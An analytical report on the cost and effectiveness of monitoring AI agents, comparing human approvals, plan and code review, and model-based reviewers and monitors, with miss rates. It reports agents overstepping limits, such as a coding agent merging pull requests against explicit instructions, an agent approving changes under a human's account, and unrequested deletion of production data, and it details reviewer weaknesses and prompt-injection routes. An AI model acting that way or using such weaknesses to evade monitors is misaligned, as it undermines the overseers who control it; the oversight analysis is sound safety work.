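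Apica also reports that 59% of organisations had ended or delayed at least one agent deployment because observability cost too much. A firm that postponed one of thirty agents by a month would count the same as one that cancelled its whole programme. The announcement doesn't give the question's wording, so respondents may have chosen cost from a list of reasons or been asked about it directly. Omdia analyst Torsten Volk offers a broader explanation in the same announcement, saying that firms can't scale up agents without exposing themselves to operational, legal and security risk. The agents firms most often shelved were for cybersecurity, legal and compliance work, and fraud detection, areas where one would expect long delays even if monitoring were free.

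In April 2026, Atomik Research surveyed 500 people in the United States who work on observability. The observability vendor groundcover commissioned the survey, published as *The Observability Imperative Report* (groundcover, 2026). In its announcement, groundcover (2026) reports in one place that 49% of respondents attributed 26–50% of their observability costs to AI workloads, and in another that 49% attributed "half" of their costs to AI. The 26–50% range is probably the actual answer band, and it includes people well below half. The stated margin of error, two percentage points, is also too small, since even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of about 4.4 points.

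Futurum (2026), a technology research firm, found that the share of organisations spending under $50,000 on observability fell by more than six percentage points between 2025 and 2026, while the share spending over $1 million doubled. Futurum takes this as a sign that firms are paying for agent monitoring before they deploy agents widely, but the budgets cover all observability. The sample also seems small. *Enterprises Prioritize Agent Observability Before They've Deployed Agents* (Futurum, 2026) reports that 139 people answered a question about buying priorities in the same survey, and 30.9% of them chose agent observability. If a similar number answered the budget question, six points would be about eight people.

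Dynatrace asked 919 senior leaders at enterprises with at least $100 million in annual revenue about their total budgets for agents, but not about the share for monitoring. Current budgets averaged $2–5 million, although about half of respondents reported less than $2 million, and 74% expected an increase in the next year.

### Do the figures fit together?

The sources give roughly similar figures for total observability budgets. Apica's respondents spent an average of $3.17 million a year, and Apica's *The Infrastructure Debt Agentic AI Is About to Call In* puts the average at about $5 million for organisations with 10,000 or more employees. Among groundcover's respondents, 39% spent between $1 million and $5 million. Honeycomb cites the research firm Gartner, which found that 36% of its clients spent over $1 million. These totals cover everything the firms run, including websites and databases.

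The estimates of AI's share are also compatible. Apica's respondents reported that their monitoring data had grown 3.7 times in a year and that AI accounted for about 43% of the growth. If so, AI now produces at least 31% of the data, which is within groundcover's 26–50% band. However, groundcover's band measures share of cost rather than data, and "AI workloads" could include chatbots and model training as well as agents.

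Spending also appears to grow much more slowly than data in Apica's figures. Observability budgets were rising by 28% a year while the volume of data nearly quadrupled, so the cost per unit of data must have fallen by about two-thirds. Firms could lower that cost by filtering data, storing less of it or negotiating discounts. The same respondents expected agents to increase their monitoring data 9.5 times within two years, and Apica uses this forecast to warn of runaway costs. If budgets kept rising by 28% a year, they would grow by about 64% over that time.

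The survey totals are far too large to consist mostly of agent traces. If AI observability takes 26% of Apica's average budget, the bottom of groundcover's band, it comes to about $820,000 a year. At LangSmith's list price for short-term storage, that would pay for tracing nearly 14 million runs a month. If the model calls in each run cost fifty cents, they would total about $82 million a year, many times the average agent budget in Dynatrace's survey. Cheaper runs would narrow the gap, and storing traces by the gigabyte could cost much more than LangSmith charges. Even so, respondents probably included monitoring of many other systems, including the databases and services that agents use.

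The 69% figure is hard to reconcile with list prices if "computing" includes the model bill, but it might not. A firm that rents its model from a provider may run very few servers of its own, so if respondents left out the provider's charges, observability could easily cost more than the rest of their computing. Small pilots could also explain the figure. An agent that completes 1,000 runs a month at fifty cents each has a model bill of $500, and a few hours of an engineer's time setting up the traces would cost more than that.

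Other evidence makes it doubtful that most firms pay for thorough recording. Only 27% of Dynatrace's respondents listed comprehensive logs and traces among the ways they validated agents' work, although 52% used logging, metrics or tracing tools to monitor agents. Dynatrace's *State of Observability 2026* (2026), a separate survey, found that 43% considered visibility into agents' decisions an important requirement and 27% were addressing it. A firm can still spend heavily on partial records, especially if it pays by the gigabyte. But observability seems unlikely to be the largest technical cost in most agent projects when so few firms record agents comprehensively.

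The respondents may also not know the answer. In a survey by the research firm IDC, sponsored by the AI platform company DataRobot (2025), 71% said they had little or no control over where their AI costs were coming from. Such a respondent can see from an invoice that the observability bill went up, but can only guess how much of the increase came from agents. None of the surveys about AI's share of the cost reports checking the answers against invoices.

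## What does human approval cost, and what does it catch?

An approval gate lets someone refuse a harmful action before an agent takes it, whereas a trace helps people work out afterwards why the agent took it. Each approval takes staff time, even when nothing is wrong. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 people, those approving an agent's actions one at a time missed more than six in seven dangerous commands. If that catch rate holds at work, spending half a minute on a routine approval makes sense only when a mistake would cost thousands of dollars. People push back far more often on plans and finished work, but studies of those reviews mostly measure objections and delay, and provide little evidence of how many harmful changes the reviewers stop.

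### Three points at which a person can step in

With per-action approval, the agent stops before a tool call and shows someone what it is about to do. With plan approval, it lists its intended steps and waits for one decision before starting work. A person can also review finished work before it takes effect. In software, this usually means a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague checks before someone merges them into the main version.

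Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to complete a task. At thirty seconds each, approving every action would take a person 20 minutes, split into 40 interruptions, and the agent would sit idle each time until someone answered. Reading a plan at the start might take three minutes, and reviewing the result at the end might take fifteen. The final review takes only a little less time than approving every action, but the reviewer can do it in one sitting and choose when.

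An approval step can also let a person edit an action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two levels in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the user to confirm a proposed action, and the other returns control so a person can change the details or add context before the action runs. The second presumably takes longer, but it lets someone correct a refund from $500 to $50 without making the agent start again.

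Approving a plan takes little of a reviewer's time because one decision covers many actions, but the agent may not follow the plan. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the step the agent described and the step it took. In one case the activity list gave a start date of 4 July while the screen showed 9 July. According to Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, a coding agent at the London start-up Bashi AI merged two pull requests despite explicit instructions to research and take no action. A plan therefore limits an agent only if the agent's permissions or sandbox also block everything outside the plan.

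The later a person checks an agent's work, the more steps they have to search for the first mistake and the more work the agent has to redo. Zhou and colleagues schedule checks by weighing the time each one takes against the expected time to find and repair errors. In one five-step example, the agent gets the first two steps right 70% of the time and the later ones 85–90% of the time. Once the user has verified the first step, the schedule with the lowest total expected time has them check after the second and third steps, then lets the last two run together.

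In a test with 48 people, schedules of this kind cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The agents were simulations with fixed error rates. The model also assumes that people always judge correctly when they check, although participants in the earlier eight-person study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

### The test with 1,053 people

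Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and had them work with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

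Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

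In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the figure was 93% when Anthropic launched auto mode. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that many people click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9% of prompts. Real users refuse 3%, about thirty times as many, so most of their refusals are probably about something other than danger, such as an agent using the wrong approach.

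Users reject 39% of the plans Claude puts to them. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which gives people something to disagree with, while an approval prompt may show only a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt displayed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a command that runs a set-up script also approves whatever the script contains. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous steps, because someone who rejects a plan for using the wrong database library might still approve one with a dangerous step.

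### Would people catch more at work?

The project wasn't the testers' own, and they wouldn't face customer complaints if the database disappeared, so a programmer guarding a live system might well read more carefully. But in other ways the test should have been easier than real work, because the testers knew that someone was watching and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real work may look routine. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work the Singapore Consensus cites, expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down with approval requests or give them harmless-looking summaries. The testers' skill level is also unclear, because the article calls them professional testers while the caption on Anthropic's chart calls them developers.

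Anthropic also sells automated review, and a low human score makes its switch to that method look better. The vendor recorded the responses, which makes them more credible, but Anthropic reported them. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

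Humans caught a much higher share of threats in a timed browser game where players approved or denied a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions, and players caught about 66% of threats on average. But the game warned them about threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous. They also raised false alarms, blocking a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. They approved obviously destructive commands only 11.7% of the time, but they approved a familiar-looking script 64.7% of the time even though the log above the prompt showed that it sent data to an outside server.

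People without a software background did about as well when supervising an agent that handled email, travel, purchases and bank data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) took 113 such people through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per decision. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. At that pace, 500 approvals would take a payments clerk a little over an hour, assuming the clerk could concentrate throughout.

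Yan's catch rate depends on what counts as harm. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which would do little harm. Only 12 let it read their bank transactions, and 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. The catch rate is about 68% without the phone call. As in the game, unwanted actions were common (more than a third of the total) and no real money was at risk.

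The human catch rate thus ranges from about 14% to 66%, and much of the difference probably comes from how often people expect trouble. At a firm, harmful actions are rare and nobody announces them in advance. These conditions are much closer to Anthropic's test than to the game, so 13.6% seems a reasonable working figure for routine approvals. It is probably too low for an unusual prompt about deleting the approver's own production database.

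### When a check pays for itself

Call the chance that an action is harmful *p*, and the loss if it goes ahead *L*. With no check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of harmful actions saves *p* × *L* × *d* on average, and the check costs *c*. The check pays when:

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* gives the break-even loss, *c* / (*p* × *d*). Thirty seconds of a programmer's time at $90 an hour costs $0.75. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the catch rate is 0.136, the break-even loss is 0.75 / (0.001 × 0.136), or about $5,500. If a harmful action would cost less than that, the firm would save money by not asking for approval.

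The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and no firm has published a measured rate. OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions makes it plausible, with seven denials, or about one in 100 of the actions that left the sandbox. But a denied action isn't necessarily harmful, and harmful actions inside the sandbox would not have been reviewed, so these rates could be much too high or too low.

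| Check, at $0.75 each | Chance of harm | Catch rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, Anthropic's overall rate | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | $5,500 |
| Every action, early in a session | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | $4,400 |
| Every action, after 50 prompts | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $15,000 |
| Every action, rate from the browser game | 1 in 1,000 | 66% | $1,100 |
| Riskier actions only | 1 in 100 | 13.6% | $550 |
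| Riskier actions only, alert reviewer (assumed) | 1 in 100 | 50% | $150 |

When a bad action can be undone, the loss is only the cost of undoing it. If restoring a badly edited file takes ten minutes, the loss is $15, and approving each edit would pay only if more than one edit in three was bad. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's API sample. At that rate, a firm whose agents take 10,000 actions would have about 80 irreversible ones to check. Checking those would take 40 minutes and cost $60, whereas checking all 10,000 would take 83 hours and cost $7,500. If one in 100 irreversible actions were harmful, each check would pay for itself once the typical loss passed $550.

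According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft similarly told a US government consultation that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. High-impact actions have a large *L*, and uncertain ones usually have a larger *p*. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with its automated reviewer on.

Yan's experiment gives little support to the idea that people check each prompt more carefully when they see fewer of them. A second group saw only 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 unrequested ones, because a model had approved the rest. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the people who saw all 18. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each. They blocked only about 40%, mostly because they had told the agent to "ask" and then approved the actions.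 Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day, but a firm shouldn't count on fewer prompts raising its catch rate.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests other ways to keep reviewers alert, such as rotating people between tasks, sharing long jobs across shifts, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved. These also cost money. The break-even loss depends on the cost of each check divided by the catch rate (*c*/*d*), so a measure that doubles the cost has to more than double the catch rate to be worthwhile. That is quite possible when reviewers catch 13.6% of problems, but not when they already catch 66%, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

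The simple rule leaves out false alarms. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If every refusal blocked a harmless action and wasted five minutes, false alarms would add about 22 cents to the average check and raise the break-even loss from $5,500 to about $7,200. This is probably an overestimate, because some refusals usefully steer the agent. The rule also assumes that one check doesn't affect the next. If fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, then each request to run the tests makes the reviewer a little less likely to notice a request to delete the backups, and a trivial approval costs the firm more than thirty seconds of the reviewer's pay.

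If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a plan covering 40 actions has about a 4% chance of including a harmful one. Spending three minutes reading the plan costs $4.50. Even if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the review would break even if a harmful action caused a loss of a little over $800, far below the break-even loss for approving the same actions one at a time. But the reviewer can only catch a harmful action that appears in the plan.

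### Reviewing finished work

Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that agents have made human review a poor use of money. At $90 an hour, that costs $360 to $540 per developer in a 40-hour week.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents' code takes longer to review than people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, though the effect size was negligible. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests take longer and attract slightly more discussion.

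Time to merge is a poor measure of staff time because it includes waiting. Faros, which sells engineering analytics, has activity data from 22,000 developers. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) says median review time has risen fivefold, and its *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* puts the increase at 441.5% between teams' periods of lowest and highest AI use. But a change that waits two days and then gets five minutes of attention has cost five minutes of salary. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the data, so the increase is mainly about people using AI tools. The changes had also grown by 51%, which would take longer to read whoever wrote them.

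Finished work meets more resistance than single actions. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones, although developers may have abandoned some of the unmerged changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Only 27.9% of their earliest reviews were approvals, and the rest were comments or requests for changes.

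By their latest reviews, the approval share had reached 42.4%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. In the same projects, the approval rate for human authors fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habit under a growing workload. But they had no measure of code quality, and all the agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have relaxed partly because the code had improved.

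Studies disagree about how often a person reviews an agent's pull request. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but only other agents took part in 57.6% of those, so a person reviewed about 30% of the total. The two studies used different samples and may define a reviewer differently. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who started the agent. The comparison with human-written code reverses depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. People may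 also be looking at more changes but spending less time on each, in which case Agarwal's trend and Yu's are both right.

The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens when AI joins the reviewers. It analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, including code written by people and by agents. Projects fell into three groups by how they had adopted AI reviewers. In two of them, review time per thousand lines of code fell once agents took part, by 2.5 days in one group (from 8.5) and 4.5 days in the other (from 10.4). The third group, which had adopted simpler AI reviewers early and heavily, saw no significant change.

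Much of the saving seems to come from people doing less. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, an agent usually posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

Review quality didn't improve in any of the groups, but Zhong and colleagues measured it by warning signs such as very large changes or long delays, not by bugs that got through. The warning sign that rose most was one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes, from 16% of human-only reviews to an average of 53% where agents took part. A project that uses the same AI tool to review everything will trigger that warning automatically. The study is therefore decent evidence that AI reviewers save time, but it only weakly indicates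 whether people who rely on them miss more bugs.

Manji's account of Bashi AI, which builds credit-analysis software for lenders, shows that a recorded approval does not prove a human made the decision. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change, partly to satisfy a security audit. All 263 changes merged into the main code from 3 October 2026, excluding automatic updates, had that approval on record. But for 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead, who kept no record of which decisions a human had made.

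The firm's two other engineers gave 259 approvals over about two and a half weeks. The median was 6.5 per reviewer on days when they approved anything. Manji didn't time the approvals, but if each took fifteen minutes, 6.5 would fill a fifth of an eight-hour day. They probably took less time than that, because the firm required a new approval whenever a branch changed, and one engineer described re-approving unchanged code as "close to zero effort". That engineer also had agents read the code and draft the reviews, then checked their findings. This saves time, but the engineer will probably miss any problem that the agents miss.

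Both engineers said review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reviewing. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the automatic checks had passed. The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

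Testing of that kind takes longer than reading, and a firm can apply the break-even rule to the extra time alone. Suppose one change in 20 has a serious fault, and another 50 minutes of testing, costing $75, raises the catch rate from 10% to 60%. The extra testing is worth its cost if the fault would cost more than $3,000. A wrong figure in a lender's credit memo could easily cost that much, but a misaligned button almost certainly wouldn't.

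## What changes when a model reviews the actions instead of a person?

Having a second model approve actions makes each approval far cheaper and removes most interruptions. In the developers' own tests, these reviewers missed between 1% and 17% of harmful actions, while the people in Anthropic's tester study missed 86%. The computing and delay that the reviews add are less certain. No developer has published a measurement, and most users of Claude Code and Codex no longer pay for the reviews separately.

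### How two stages save money

Suppose Claude Code is fixing a bug. It reads four files, edits three of them, runs a script twice and uploads a report to a company server. In auto mode, the reads and edits go ahead without review, so a second model reviews only the two script runs and the upload. For each of these, Anthropic first tells the reviewing model to answer with a single word and to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs at once. If it says to block, it gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer decides.

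Call the cost of the one-word check *c*₁, the cost of full reasoning *c*₂, and the share of actions that the first check flags *q*. The average cost of a review is:

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the one-word check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Harmful actions are rare enough to ignore in this calculation, so *q* is about 8.5%. If that check costs 1 unit and full reasoning costs 20 (an assumed figure), the average review costs 1 + 0.085 × 20, or 2.7 units, compared with 20 if every action got full reasoning.

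Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls included reads and edits that skip review. If they did, the filter flags a larger share of the calls it checks. If only a quarter of the calls reached it, *q* would be 34% and the average review would cost 7.8 units, still well under half of 20.

The ratio of 20 may be too high when cost is measured in money. The reviewer has to read the session before it can judge the next action, and providers charge for that reading even if no reasoning follows. The second stage is cheap to start because it reuses almost all of the text the first stage has just processed, and providers charge less for cached text. Anthropic (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read, $0.20 per million read from the cache and $10 per million written.

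Suppose a check reads 20,000 tokens and full reasoning adds 1,000. At those prices, the one-word check costs 4 cents and the second stage costs 1.4 cents. The average review then costs about 4.1 cents, compared with 5 cents for reasoning about every action from the start, so the filter saves less than a fifth. It would save over half if the first check could also read most of the session from the cache. The filter probably saves a larger share of the time, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and most actions need only a one-token answer.

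If a model's review costs 4 cents, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the model catches 83% of harmful actions, the review breaks even when a harmful action would cause a loss of $0.04 / (0.001 × 0.83), or about $48. The break-even loss for a person's approval is $5,500.

Skipping review for most actions saves more than using a lighter review on all of them. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, only 7.2% left the sandbox and needed a review. Using full reasoning on just those, at 20 units each, would average 1.4 units across all actions, about half of what the two-stage check would use if it ran on every action. Running the two-stage check on only the 7.2% would bring the average down to 0.2 units. Skipping review is only worthwhile if the unreviewed actions are harmless or easy to undo. Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip review because programmers can inspect and reverse them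 with version control.

Other parts of the design increase the number of reviews. Auto mode sets aside permission rules broad enough to let the agent run nearly any command, since they would let the riskiest commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 5% of active terminal users allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. Delegating work to other agents also adds reviews. The reviewer checks the task before a helper agent starts, the helper's actions as it works, and the whole job when it finishes. Five helpers would add ten reviews on top of those for their individual actions.

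Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the record the reviewer reads, leaving the user's messages and the actions the agent is trying to take. This is mainly for safety, so that neither the agent nor text on a hostile web page can persuade the reviewer to allow an action, but a shorter record also costs less to review. Restoring the removed text made results worse on the test set of overstepping agents. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

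### What the second stage gives up

Full reasoning cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through some harmful actions that the filter had stopped. Misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases of overstepping, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

If ten of 10,000 reviewed actions were harmful, the filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms and miss fewer than one harmful action on average. Adding the second stage would cut the false alarms to about 40 but increase the misses to nearly two.

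Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The agent usually finds another way after a block, so a false alarm may only lead to a single retry. At five cents a retry, avoiding 810 of them saves about $40, which would cover little of the loss from a deleted database. But false alarms also count towards the limit of 20 blocks, after which auto mode pauses and asks a person. With the filter alone, a session would reach that limit after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore looks much more valuable for sessions that run overnight, when a pause could leave the agent idle for eight hours.

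The 17% miss rate comes from so few cases, with only about nine misses, that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, but a substantial improvement for someone who skips the checks. The second group isn't small, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off before auto mode became the default.

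OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a simpler design. Trębacz and colleagues describe a separate agent running GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, with its reasoning set to low. It has no one-word filter, but it reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so a cheaper reviewer would probably make more mistakes.

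| Test | Type of case | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, agents overstepping instructions | 52 real actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, sending data outside | 1,000 synthetic actions | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, agents overstepping instructions | Synthetic | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, planted instructions, three kinds of attack | Synthetic | 0.7% |
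| Trębacz and colleagues, planted instructions, all kinds | Synthetic | 9.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, hard cases from MonitoringBench | Whole runs | 3.9% |

Anthropic's real cases produced the highest miss rate in the table, about three times the rate on its synthetic data transfers. OpenAI's tests were largely synthetic, so its reviewer may well miss more than 10% of overstepping in real work. The MonitoringBench figure is also generous to the reviewer, because it counts a run as caught if the reviewer rejects any action in it. However, OpenAI says most of the additional misses across all kinds of planted instructions were cases the reviewer rated too minor to block, and its researchers often agreed.

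These results may already be out of date. Anthropic ran the first set of tests on Sonnet 4.6, and its reviewer now uses Sonnet 5 by default. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. Newer reviewers could be better, but the agents they review are also more capable.

### How often work still stops for a person

In OpenAI's snapshot, three of the 720 reviewed actions stopped for a person, whereas manual approval would have stopped all of them. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that such stops generally fall by a factor of roughly 200, depending on the work and on how tightly a firm sets its sandbox.

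The time a person spends on reviews depends heavily on how many actions the reviewer sends them. Anthropic recounts that before auto mode, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a reviewer that approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person on Slack. At that rate, OpenAI's 720 actions would have produced 72 messages. At thirty seconds each, they would take 36 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for three stops. Most of that gap comes from how few actions OpenAI's reviewer denies, and the rest from giving the agent a chance to recover before anyone gets a message.

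Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reviews actions with a small model that can open files before deciding whether to block them. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the example of a command to run a Python script, which might be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. Cursor's model blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with about 1% in OpenAI's snapshot. About 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once.

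Cursor compares that 7% with an earlier figure of roughly 40% at some enterprise customers, but the two aren't comparable because the 40% was a share of actions blocked and the 7% is a share of chats interrupted. A chat with fifty actions counts as interrupted even if only one of them was stopped. The 4% is more comparable to the 40%, though it leaves out all the actions that Cursor allows without review.

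One team at Gusto, a payroll software company, found a denial in about 10% of its session transcripts. The agent recovered from some of these denials by itself, so probably fewer than 10% of sessions needed a person. Anthropic reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Part of that increase may come from people giving auto mode longer jobs.

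These rates don't measure whether the reviewer blocked the right actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI publish miss rates alongside their interruption figures, while Cursor describes its tests without giving the results.

A firm that builds its own reviewer also has to build and maintain tests like these. Cursor started with about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, reduced them to 6,122 labelled examples, and then generated dangerous cases that rarely occur in normal use. It ran the same cases repeatedly, because a reviewer that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions. Whenever the team changed its categories of risky behaviour, it had to relabel or rebuild the test set. Nuro's engineer dropped the home-made reviewer once Anthropic released auto mode.

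### Do firms come to less harm?

In the tester study, auto mode's catch rate stayed at 89% regardless of session length. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that human testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

Keeping a person's approval in addition to the model's would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. At 75 cents per approval and one harmful action in 1,000, the added approval would pay for itself only if a harmful action cost at least around $130,000. This assumes the approver clicks through as the testers did. An engineer who carefully checks a database migration should catch many more problems, and a harmful migration could easily cost more than $130,000.

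Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model scored each session for how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows in a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's rate was lower at every level of severity.

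This evidence is weaker than the tester study because auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users may have kept manual approval for dangerous work. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode and checks each command by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people were excellent reviewers.

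The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic hasn't published the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so either mode could have the lower overall rate of serious harm. Still, the result makes it unlikely that auto mode caused enough harm to outweigh the time it saved.

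Some firms use both kinds of review, depending on the risk of the action. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company with 550 employees, made auto mode its standard setting, but its platform engineering manager configured the reviewer not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. The Nuro engineer likewise returns to manual approval when Claude comments on a colleague's code. A person can judge these actions quickly and the agent can't take them back, so manual approval makes more sense for them than for repeated test commands.

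### Reading whole runs and finished code

A model can also review an agent's work after it ends, when a slow review no longer delays the agent. OpenAI does this with the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor sees the whole session, including the agent's private reasoning and tool results, and passes suspicious sessions to a person. It covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

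Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one for every 20,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

At that rate, people's time is a small part of the cost. If each alert took someone half an hour, 1,000 alerts would take 500 hours, or $45,000 at $90 an hour. Computing would cost $1 million if the model read 20 million runs at an assumed five cents each. A firm with a few thousand runs a month could have them all read for a few hundred dollars at that price, but it would still need someone who knew how to handle an alert.

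The low alert rate might mean the agents mostly behave, or it might mean the monitor misses a lot. Tarre reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. The monitor did flag every session that employees had separately reported, plus others that nobody had. That is encouraging, but employees presumably report the cases that are easiest to notice.

By July 2026 OpenAI had moved towards monitoring runs in progress. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that reviewing single actions isn't enough for an agent that works for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. OpenAI's newer monitor follows the whole run and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

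OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them and missed only low-severity ones, though the company gives no rates. Following a whole run must cost more than checking one command because there is much more to read, and a monitor that rereads everything at each step would become very expensive on a long job.

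Checking finished code takes fewer tokens than writing it, at least in OpenAI's experience. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested a model that reviews code on problems that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. Using more tokens mostly reduced false alarms. However, when the token budget was tight, the share of problems it caught fell faster for code written by a model than for code written by a person.

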